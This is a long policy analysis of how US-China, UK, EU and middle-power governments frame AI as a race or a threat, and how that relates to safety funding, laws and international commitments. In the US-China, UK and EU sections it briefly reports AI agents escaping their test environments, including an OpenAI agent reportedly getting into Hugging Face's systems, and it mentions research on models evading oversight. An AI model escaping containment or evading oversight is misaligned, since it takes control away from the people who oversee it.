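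On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic at the summit, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported the same day that Xi was urging AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, contradicting Trump's claim about China.

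Both governments then published what they had agreed. Stan (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, where AI is seventh of the eight items.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | On risks and benefits | On risks and benefits |
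| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which both leaders agreed to use | "AI" |

The two versions match closely on substance, so the dialogue and the channel are the firmest commitments of the year. They differ on the name, although the White House had presented it as one the leaders agreed on. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so a "super intelligence dialogue" is not necessarily about machines far more capable than people.

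An incident channel could be useful even to governments that distrust each other. If one country's AI system malfunctioned and damaged computers in the other, the damage might look like a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But neither government has defined an incident. According to Stan, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but Berkowitz found it unclear what would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. By mid-November the governments still had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

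The governments also disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". He presented supporters of international regulation, rather than China, as the threat. Three days after Xi's visit ended, Guo said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, but that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide. Analysts consulted for CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole, but valued its working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

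### What Shenzhen added

On 10 November Bessent gave a speech in New York to prepare for the next meeting. He said the American aim was to "de-risk, not to decouple" (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the dialogue to include sharing methods for testing AI. That would go considerably further than the September texts, which mention only an exchange of views.

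Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they had agreed it was good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to the same article.

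Bessent described a more specific agreement the next day. He said the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The first promise would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Either would extend the principle Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

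Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control and a call from Trump for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". It does not mention minimum guardrails, a military pledge, or whether the AI exchange due in November took place.

| Commitment | American evidence | Chinese evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel | White House fact sheet | Official list |
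| Sharing test methods | Bessent's speech | Not on the September list |
| Minimum guardrails | Trump's interview | Not in Xinhua's account |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview | Only a general remark on human control |

Xi may have agreed to more than Xinhua reported, and Chinese officials might not have wanted to publicise a limit on their armed forces. Alternatively, Bessent might have described a polite exchange as a commitment. It would be unwise to count the pledge until the Chinese government confirms it. Both countries score a 2 either way, because the dialogue and the channel are enough for that score.

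### Whether rivalry prevents cooperation or prompts it

Someone who thinks race narratives weaken cooperation can point out that these steps require little sacrifice, since no company has to delay a model. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers use remotely. In the interview about the military pledge, Bessent also said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the new curbs to test a fragile détente.

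The United States has cooperated much more closely with Britain than with China. The American and British safety institutes tested leading models together in 2024, while nothing that Washington and Beijing have published commits them to a joint test. But the United States and Britain are also allies with decades of shared intelligence work, so their closer cooperation does not show that a softer narrative about China would have led to joint tests with Beijing.

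The opposite view is that fear of a capable rival brought the two governments together. Close allies have less need for a special channel to prove that an accident was not an attack. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, when each had good reason to fear the other. If Chinese AI were weak, American officials would have less reason to care what happened when it malfunctioned. Berkowitz similarly argues that by making the agreement, the two countries acknowledge how seriously they compete.

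This view doesn't depend on the claim in Chinese state media that the Americans entered the talks because they feared losing. A government confident of its lead can still want a warning when a rival's system goes wrong. The claim also flatters Beijing, and American officials were saying publicly that their country was ahead. Bessent thought China was probably "many years behind" in making its own advanced chips.

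A third explanation is that both governments became more worried about AI itself. Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank in Washington, argued before the talks that recent incidents with rogue AI made it urgent to discuss loss of control, despite the two countries' distrust of each other. Tsinghua CISS cited an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during a test into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. If such incidents drove the talks, the threat that led the governments to cooperate despite their rivalry was AI. Xi's remark in Shenzhen fits this explanation well. Trump's statements fit it less well, although he went from expecting no guardrails in September to favouring minimal ones in November. The administration's race narrative hardly changed between those dates, so it cannot explain the shift.

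The talks show that governments which describe AI as a race can still negotiate about its risks. They may, however, accept only measures that do not affect who is ahead. A channel for communicating about accidents would meet that condition. Sharing test methods might not, because a government that shows how it tests models for cyberattack skills could also reveal what its own models can do. Joint limits on training would affect the race directly, and neither government has announced any.

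Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Agreeing on what counts as an incident would be modest progress, and would let observers check later whether either government had kept its promise to use the channel. A joint test of a Chinese or American model would be much stronger evidence against even the narrower claim.

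## The United Kingdom: from AI safety to AI security

Britain has kept the same AI testing institute while its ministers have twice changed how they describe AI. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, presented AI as a danger that the state needed to understand. The Labour government elected in 2024 presented it mainly as a source of growth. Andy Burnham, who became Labour prime minister in July 2026, now warns that people could lose control of it. This second change happened under the same party, unlike the American change in 2025, so party alone cannot explain it.

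### Who the villains are

A week before the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak (2023) warned in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that AI could help terrorists and criminals, and that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of it. The only race he described was between companies. He wanted the government to test AI so that developers would not be "marking their own homework", partly because they had an incentive to build the best models quickest. He also defended inviting China to the summit, arguing that a serious strategy had to engage every leading AI power.

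The second text is the opening of the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Peter Kyle, who then headed the department, commissioned the plan from Matt Clifford. Kyle warns in his foreword that Britain "risks falling behind" American and Chinese advances. Clifford adds that without a stake in advanced AI, the country could see decisions about science and work made "entirely outside our borders". The law firm Hogan Lovells' review, *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, describes a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth".

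Burnham's text is a news story from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It summarises what he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on 30 November and quotes a statement from him. He warned that AI was advancing towards "systems that could build themselves without human control". The story also mentions a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that AI tools had apparently made possible.

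One reader assigned these codes as an illustration.

| Item | Sunak, 2023 | Action Plan opening, 2025 | Burnham, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes | The government; partner countries; AI companies | The government; AI companies; researchers and entrepreneurs | The government; other governments |
| Villains | Terrorists; criminals; AI itself | None | AI itself; cyberattackers and other "bad actors" |
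| Victims | The public | None | The public; the DWP |
| Race plot | No | Yes | No |
| Moral | Test AI before regulating it | Invest in AI and adopt it faster | Agree internationally to keep humans in control |
| Devil-angel score | (3 − 3) / (3 + 3) = 0 | (3 − 0) / (3 + 0) = +1 | (2 − 2) / (2 + 2) = 0 |

AI companies count as heroes in Sunak's speech because they had given the government access to their models. A reader who thought Sunak distrusted them too much to treat them as heroes would score the speech −0.2. Burnham wants independent experts to check developers, and his score rises to +0.2 if those experts count as heroes. Whether the Action Plan has a race plot is also debatable, since Britain was third and mainly wanted to avoid slipping further back.

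None of these texts has a rival state as its villain. Other ministerial speeches contain more race talk, but they don't clearly have one either. In *Winning for Britain on AI*, her first speech on AI, Kyle's successor Liz Kendall said that "we are in a race for the future". In *Peter Kyle's Mansion House speech 2025*, Kyle told Britain to "think like the US, not act like the USSR", but he used the Soviet Union as an example of failure, because it could not copy American microchips, and not as a threat.

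### What the institute receives

Published figures for the institute's budget seem to conflict, mostly because they cover different periods or different things.

| Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| £100 million | The taskforce that preceded the institute; no period given |
| £66 million | The institute in the 2025/26 financial year |
| £240 million | The institute from 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| £120 million | Extra money for the institute in the autumn 2026 Budget; no period given |
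| £500 million | The Budget's money for testing AI, cyber defence and protecting public services |

The most reliable figures are in the spending plans that DSIT (2025) published while it was responsible for the AI Security Institute. The plans allocated £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, though DSIT cautioned that these figures were a guide and might differ from actual spending. The institute's website lists its funding as £66 million "per financial year", which matches the plans only for 2025/26. The Centre for Future Generations' figure of £100 million until 2030 is far too low, because the plans allocated about two-thirds of that for 2025/26 alone.

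Funding therefore stayed high under the growth narrative, but the plans cut the yearly budget by 9 percent and then froze it for four years, during which inflation would reduce its value. DSIT said the money was meant to "maintain current operations". At £60 million a year, the budget is still several times the roughly $10 million that the American institute receives.

According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the £240 million was part of £2 billion for carrying out the Action Plan. So 12 percent of the growth plan's funding went to a body that studies AI's dangers. Clifford had recommended continuing to "support and grow" the institute, partly because it gave Britain international influence.

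The larger increase came under Burnham. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the additional £120 million on 24 October. The Treasury did not specify a period for the money, but if it were spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, the yearly budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

In July 2026, DSIT (2026) reported that the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested over 30 of the most advanced models and had secured access agreements with the major developers. The institute tests some models before release. Computer Weekly reported that the government said the same month it would move the institute from a science department into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which would put it closer to the centre of power.

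On the scales used for other countries, one reader would give Britain 2 for testing capacity and 2 for international commitments under Sunak, Labour before Burnham, and Burnham. Britain's refusal to sign in Paris doesn't change the score for commitments, because the institute continued its joint work with other countries.

### What the new name changed

Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a few months before the American institute also lost "safety" from its name. The UK government announced the change as a "reset", but ten days later Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

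That is hard to reconcile with the institute's original remit. Sunak had promised that it would explore all the risks of AI, including "social harms like bias and misinformation". Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other DSIT programmes were handling. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact objected to the narrower remit, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). It is unclear how much work stopped, since Kyle maintained that these subjects had never been central.

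He also gave the institute a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers release them openly.

The institute continued the research most relevant to severe risks. In his letter, Kyle kept chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks on the agenda, and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves". The institute still studies whether AI systems behave as intended, how people can control systems that don't, and whether models could copy themselves or evade oversight. It also studies how AI could influence people's views, so it has kept some work on social questions.

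Kyle's statement to Parliament hints at a rival state. He praised American companies for taking security seriously, insisted on scrutinising models "regardless of their jurisdiction of origin", and wanted "the democratic world" to keep its lead in AI. He did not name the threat, but a lenient reader would take him to mean China. If so, fear of a rival was a reason to test more models, as it was in the American budget request.

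### A testing body without a law

Britain scores 0 for legal duties under all three governments, because no law requires developers of advanced AI to assess or report its risks. Sunak argued that the government could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand, and he wanted to build expertise first. That argument weakens as the expertise grows, and by January 2025 Clifford thought it essential that the government quickly clarify how it would regulate the most advanced models.

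In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. The minister, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, began by calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation", which also opens the prime minister's foreword to the government response to the Action Plan. Clark then said existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems where people use them. When asked in October about giving the institute binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025) described its scientific research.

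There is a reasonable case for keeping the institute separate from enforcement, but it is an argument about who should enforce a duty to test, and another regulator could do that. A minister quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* argued that developers give the institute early access because they respect it, and Clifford wanted any new rules to preserve that trust. Companies might show the institute less if it could fine them.

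The voluntary system has also disappointed some MPs. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained in May 2026 that the institute's pre-release checks had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. The minister replied that some of the images were already illegal.

In September a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). His government plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would not require AI developers to test their models, so the score would stay at 0.

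Sunak and Burnham both presented AI itself as a danger and put money into testing, but neither proposed a legal duty on developers, so the effect of a threat narrative seems limited. The American race narrative was most closely connected with removing such duties, which Britain did not have.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's international principles are to take the form of a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would rest on four guardrails:

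- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers disclose what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

So far the compact is a British proposal. Burnham had been working towards something like it since at least September, when he presented Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Britain's score for international commitments should not rise until other governments agree to something specific.

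The second and third guardrails would go beyond British law. Burnham is asking companies to be open about risks and offering them the institute's help with evaluation, but he cannot compel disclosure or access in Britain. Other governments could fairly ask why Britain has not legislated first. Burnham could answer that most leading developers are foreign and might delay releases in Britain if it acted alone.

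Getting the United States and China to agree will be harder, given their opposing views on global governance. They might accept a compact that merely affirmed human control, as they accepted the New Delhi declaration, but agreeing to a deadline for developers to report incidents would be a much better sign of cooperation.

### Whether the story or the institute came first

The British record offers some support for the idea that presenting AI itself as the threat helps safety work. The institute began under one such narrative and received its largest known funding increase shortly before another, whereas the growth narrative accompanied a small cut. The 2026 increase is weaker evidence, because the Treasury announced the extra £120 million five weeks before Burnham's warning and justified its wider package by the need to resist cyber and biological threats and to depend less on foreign technology.

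AI incidents may explain both the money and the warning. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister about the escape of OpenAI agents into Hugging Face's systems in July. A government facing several incidents of this kind might spend more on testing, regardless of which narrative its prime minister preferred.

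The institute also helped shape the new threat narrative. It briefed Burnham in a letter of 29 November, which he asked it to publish the next day. According to The Straits Times, the institute warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems. Burnham told MPs that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", CNA reported. Part of the link between threat narratives and safety policy may therefore run from policy to narrative, because a government that pays experts to look for dangers will hear about more of them, and its leaders will have more to warn about.

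The institute survived the growth years because each government found its own use for it, not just because officials had grown used to it. Sunak expected leadership in safe AI to attract jobs and investment, and Clifford valued the institute's influence abroad. In April 2026, Kendall argued that Britain must shape its AI future or be "left at its mercy", and cited the institute as an example of the government's new way of working, according to DSIT's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. This adaptability has protected the institute better than the law has. The institute has no statutory powers, so a government that found no use for it could shrink it without repealing any.

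## The European Union: fear of falling behind alongside binding rules

The European Union (EU) imposes legal duties on AI developers that Britain does not, although its leaders also describe AI as a race. On 27 July 2026 an amendment to its AI Act came into force, postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI by a year or more. Six days later, as scheduled, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine the developers of the most capable models, so the safety duties on the companies leading the race were not delayed.

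### Competition as an argument for rules

European officials worried about falling behind well before the AI Act existed. *EU's Artificial intelligence policy* (af Malmborg, 2021) examines five texts that the Commission and its expert group produced between 2018 and 2020. In the earliest, the Commission compared AI to the steam engine and electricity and warned that "the stakes could not be higher". Af Malmborg interprets AI as the hero of this story, in which governments that fail to act risk lagging behind and the remedy is a common European policy, with the Commission as its natural coordinator.

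In 2018 the Commission concluded that "amid fierce global competition, a solid European framework is needed". This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if race narratives predicted weaker safety commitments. The reasoning makes sense for the EU, because a company can grow more easily under a single law than under 27 national ones. *Narrative dynamics in European Commission AI policy* (af Malmborg, 2023) followed the process through to a concrete proposal and found that the Commission tied its AI policy to the single market. Common rules could therefore look like a way to help Europe compete.

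The 2021 paper is better evidence that this story existed than of how dominant it was. It is mainly theoretical, uses passages chosen for their strong narrative content, and acknowledges a risk of confirmation bias.

### Three texts and no foreign villain

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) was an early step toward the AI Act. The Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) came out eight months after the Act became law. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, gave the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* in Paris in February 2025, and it appears between the other two in the table. One reader assigned the codes as an illustration.

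| Item | White Paper opening, 2020 | Paris speech, 2025 | Action Plan opening, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes | EU institutions; member states | EU institutions; companies and investors; researchers | EU institutions; member states; companies; researchers |
| Villains | AI itself | None | None |
| Victims | Citizens | None | None |
| Race plot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Moral | Promote AI and regulate its risks | Invest, adopt AI and cut red tape | Invest, adopt AI and make compliance easier |
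| Devil-angel score | (2 − 1) / (2 + 1) = +0.33 | (3 − 0) / (3 + 0) = +1 | (4 − 0) / (4 + 0) = +1 |

The White Paper's score is the least certain. Its first paragraph lists discrimination, intrusion into private life and criminal misuse among AI's risks. A reader who also counted criminals as villains would score it 0, and one who thought the list too mild to make AI a villain would score it +1. Counting AI as a hero too, as af Malmborg did with the 2018 text, would give +0.5.

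None of the three portrays a rival state as a villain. In Paris, von der Leyen treated the United States and China as competitors, mentioning them only to reject the idea that they had already won, because "global leadership is still up for grabs". She also wanted Europe to build on its own strengths, such as industrial data and open-source software, rather than copy others.

The Action Plan comes closer to blaming someone in a later passage on chips, where the Commission writes that "the latest geopolitical developments" show why Europe needs secure supplies. The footnote links to a statement by two commissioners about American limits on chip exports. A lenient reader could therefore find an unnamed villain in the passage, but it would be the United States, Europe's main ally, rather than China.

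Von der Leyen blames foreign states when she talks about other subjects. In the *State of the Union 2026 Address*, she accused Russia of interference and said that a "second China shock" in trade was already causing deindustrialisation. Diplomatic politeness alone therefore doesn't explain the lack of villains in the AI texts. Europe buys much of its AI from American companies, which may make it awkward to present them as enemies.

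### From protecting citizens to catching up

The 2020 White Paper begins with the benefits and harms of AI for Europeans, and mentions competition as background. The 2025 Action Plan begins with the ambition to become "a leading AI continent" and has no comparable list of harms. It presents the AI Act as a European strength because the Act gives the whole market one set of safety rules, but adds that smaller companies need help to comply.

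A European Parliament research briefing, *Making Europe an AI continent*, also describes the plan as a sign of the Commission's growing attention to competitiveness. After the Paris summit, DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) concluded that competition had replaced safety as EU leaders' main focus. It quoted French President Emmanuel Macron, who wanted Europe to simplify its rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world".

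However, coding only the openings exaggerates the change. A few pages into the White Paper, the Commission already called for more "technological sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology, and wrote that "the race for global leadership is ongoing" in sectors such as health and transport. These themes later moved from the body of the text to the front. The Commission's view of regulation changed more. It had presented regulation as a way to win trust and customers, and now also treated it as a burden to reduce.

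Members of the European Parliament seem to have changed their narratives less. Goldmann and Plümer's study, summarised in CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed AI*, found that the underlying narratives stayed much the same despite the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Yet the law changed a great deal in that period. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and lawmakers added such duties after ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT's release probably explains this addition better than a change in narratives does.

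### Duties on the most capable models

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must notify the Commission and then:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it behave dangerously
- assess and reduce serious risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and attack

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

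These scores are one reader's illustration.

| Measure | 2024 to July 2025 | August 2025 to July 2026 | Since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Legal duties (0 to 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Capacity to test (0 to 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| International commitments (0 to 3) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The score for legal duties rose twice after the race narrative appeared in the Paris speech. The speech did not cause these rises, because lawmakers had set the dates for the duties in 2024, but the Commission had over a year to seek a delay and did not get one. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluation of the leading companies. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what he wanted had become law in Europe a year earlier.

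The EU scores 1 on capacity because it has the power to test models but has not established a record of testing them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, has listed more than 125 staff. That figure includes people who promote AI or fund research, so it is unclear how many can evaluate a leading model. Unlike Britain's institute, the AI Office can demand access to models, but it may have fewer people able to test them.

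### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The July 2026 amendment is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems and the new ban.

| Provision | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
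| AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

The first delay is 16 months and the second a year, and both reduce protection. For example, someone rejected by a faulty hiring system in 2027 will not benefit from the checks that the original law would have required by then. The score for legal duties does not reflect these losses because it covers only developers of advanced AI, so a score of 2 does not mean that European safety policy became stronger in every respect.

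The Omnibus loosened some rules but strengthened regulation in other ways. The Commission originally proposed giving the AI Office more power over products that developers build on their own general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the Council, where member governments vote on EU laws, added the ban during the 2026 negotiations.

### Whether the race story explains the delay

Competitiveness language rose before the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025. Von der Leyen promised in Paris to "cut red tape", and two months later the Action Plan called for easier compliance. In September 2025 she told the European Parliament that "a European AI is crucial for our independence", according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *New Europe must emerge*.

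This sequence fits the claim better than the American record does, since Trump revoked Biden's order before most of his administration's talk of an AI race. But the Paris speech and the Action Plan both combine a race narrative with a promise to ease the rules, and may only have announced a policy that officials had already chosen. Similar language also preceded the AI Act, so the same worry came before both the rules and their delay.

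Industry pressure is a serious alternative explanation. In July 2025 a group of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The letter came from the European AI Champions Initiative. In Paris, von der Leyen had welcomed the initiative's pledge of €150 billion in investment. A Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems. In September 2026 Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, accused the Commission of having "teamed up with the tech industry" to deregulate (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*).

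The Commission's own explanation was that technical standards were late. The AI Act sets out general requirements for high-risk systems, and European standards bodies write the detail. Companies that follow the standards are presumed to comply with the law. Without the standards, companies would have had to meet these requirements in August 2026 with no agreed way to do so. Developers of general-purpose models had less reason to complain, because they had a code of practice from July 2025.

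Which duties the EU delayed is more informative than when it delayed them:

| Explanation | Duties one would expect the EU to delay first |
|---|---|
| Fear of losing the AI race | Those on the most capable models |
| American pressure | Those on general-purpose models, whose leading developers are mostly American |
| European companies' lobbying | Both sets |
| Late standards | Those on high-risk systems |

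Only the last row matches what happened. The companies behind the July letter got half of what they asked for. The EU kept safety tests for the most advanced models and postponed them for toys, which a government would be unlikely to do if it thought the tests would make it lose the race. American pressure was real, and Vance had criticised heavy regulation at the same Paris summit, but the duties that most affected American developers stayed in place.

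Late standards alone don't explain the delay. The Commission could have written its own temporary specifications, and a government less worried about costs might have tried harder to keep the original dates. The wider push for simplification must also have made a delay easier to propose. By September 2026 the Commission had made 12 omnibus proposals, which von der Leyen said would save about €17 billion a year in administrative costs. The Commission could justify a programme that large without invoking a race in AI. Most likely, concern about competitiveness made the Commission willing to delay some rules, and the missing standards determined which ones.

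The race narrative might still weaken the surviving duties by making the Commission timid about enforcing them. The Commission has not had its enforcement powers long enough to rule this out.

### Money for gigafactories and money for safety

The spending figures fit the claim better than the legal record does. In April 2025 the Commission hoped to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. Each would have more than 100,000 advanced processors, compared with up to 25,000 in the best of the EU's existing "AI factories". By November 2026 the plan had grown to seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua.

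The Commission doesn't appear to publish a yearly figure for the AI Office's safety work, so the money entry is blank. One known sum is a 2025 tender worth about €9 million, or 0.03 percent of the gigafactory plan, for outside help in assessing risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The gigafactory money would fund a body like Britain's institute, at £60 million (roughly €70 million) a year, for more than 400 years.

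The comparison exaggerates the difference in public priorities, because private investors would pay for part of the gigafactories and because such facilities cost far more than a team that tests models. A government could fund safety generously and still spend a hundred times as much on computing. The figures do show that the race narrative came with a large spending programme, while the corresponding spending on safety is too small or too scattered to find.

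Computing power could also help the EU test models. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that the ability to evaluate AI grows with technical skill and talent at the frontier. If she is right, an EU that only bought foreign models would find it harder to check them. But the Action Plan presents the gigafactories as places to build models and reserves none of their capacity for testing.

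### Pacing the frontier

Von der Leyen changed her narrative again in her State of the Union address in September 2026, after the postponement had become law. A year earlier, she had linked European AI to independence. Now she told the European Parliament that Europe did not need to develop the most advanced technology to gain the most from it, and she no longer presented coming second in building models as a loss. She presented AI as the threat, warning of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of models that improve themselves, and pointing to AI agents that had escaped from their test environments.

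Her evidence for slowing down came largely from the industry. She said company chiefs had called for slowing work on self-improving models, and argued that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too". She took the phrase "pace the frontier" from Amodei. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained to Soares and Jahangir that the speech copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". A government can evidently get its threat narrative, as well as its race narrative, from the companies it regulates.

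The new narrative has not yet led to new duties. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists two relevant pledges: to bring the leading AI companies together to discuss pacing, and to keep working with partner countries on model evaluation and early warning. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting and named no companies. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, still saw no "clear red lines" and no explanation of what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system was under human control.

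The race narrative has also persisted. In Dublin in November, von der Leyen called for faster use of AI alongside efforts to limit its risks, according to Newpost's *Φον ντερ Λάιεν* (2026). Since August, the Commission has been able to order companies to hand over their safety evaluations, so it had less need than other governments to ask them for a discussion.

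## Middle powers: Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia

Governments that are unlikely to build the world's best AI can still compete for rank, investment or growth. South Korea's government wants the country to become one of the top three AI powers, and it has the strictest AI safety law of these five countries. India's government has talked mostly about development and wider access to AI, but it has no such law and has set aside very little money for safety. This contrast suggests that competitive narratives alone don't make governments neglect safety.

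### Four texts and little rivalry

Recent Canadian and Australian texts express concern about the country's place in the world without accusing a rival. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in June 2026. In *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*, Mark Carney promised AI that would be safe, reliable and "sovereign", meaning that Canadians would control it.

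Australia's *National AI Plan* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) opens with a foreword by two ministers and an introduction. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese took a more combative line in *AI in Australia's interests* in July 2026. One reader assigned these codes as an illustration.

| Item | Canadian strategy | Carney's speech | Australian plan | Albanese's speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
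| Heroes | The government; Canadian innovators; like-minded countries | The government; researchers; Canadian companies; hospital staff; allies | The government; businesses; unions; researchers | The government; parents; universities; companies building AI in Australia; intelligence allies |
| Villains | None | Foreign suppliers; AI itself | None | Foreign monopolies; companies that take artists' work; extremists; "state actors" |
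| Victims | Children; citizens | The public; children; Canadian companies | The public | Artists and journalists; workers; young people |
| Race plot | Yes | No | No | No |
| Moral | Build trust so that people adopt AI | Adopt AI, and buy it abroad only as a last resort | Attract investment and rely mostly on existing laws | Set national rules and build AI at home |
| Devil-angel score | (3 − 0) / (3 + 0) = +1 | (5 − 2) / (5 + 2) = +0.43 | (4 − 0) / (4 + 0) = +1 | (5 − 4) / (5 + 4) = +0.11 |

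Japan, South Korea and India have no devil-angel scores, so comparisons with them rest on their goals, laws and budgets.

Whether Canada's strategy presents AI as a race is debatable. The government writes that "nations that lead in AI will increasingly shape global markets" and the balance of power, which implies that countries that follow will lose out. But the government does not aim to come first, and a strict reader could argue that a country can follow the leaders and still control the AI it uses.

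The Australian plan cites international rankings but does not present AI as a race. According to its introduction, Australians rank third in the world for use of Anthropic's Claude, adjusted for population, and only the United States attracted more data-centre investment in 2024. The plan does not suggest that a lower ranking would be a disaster.

Albanese's speech comes closest to a threat narrative. He warned against handing Australia's sovereignty to "foreign monopolies", and said extremists and "state actors" were already using AI for propaganda and disinformation. This casts foreign governments as a villain, although he named none and gave them only one sentence. He also used social media platforms as an example of a technology that governments regulated too late, and the score falls to 0 if they count as a villain too.

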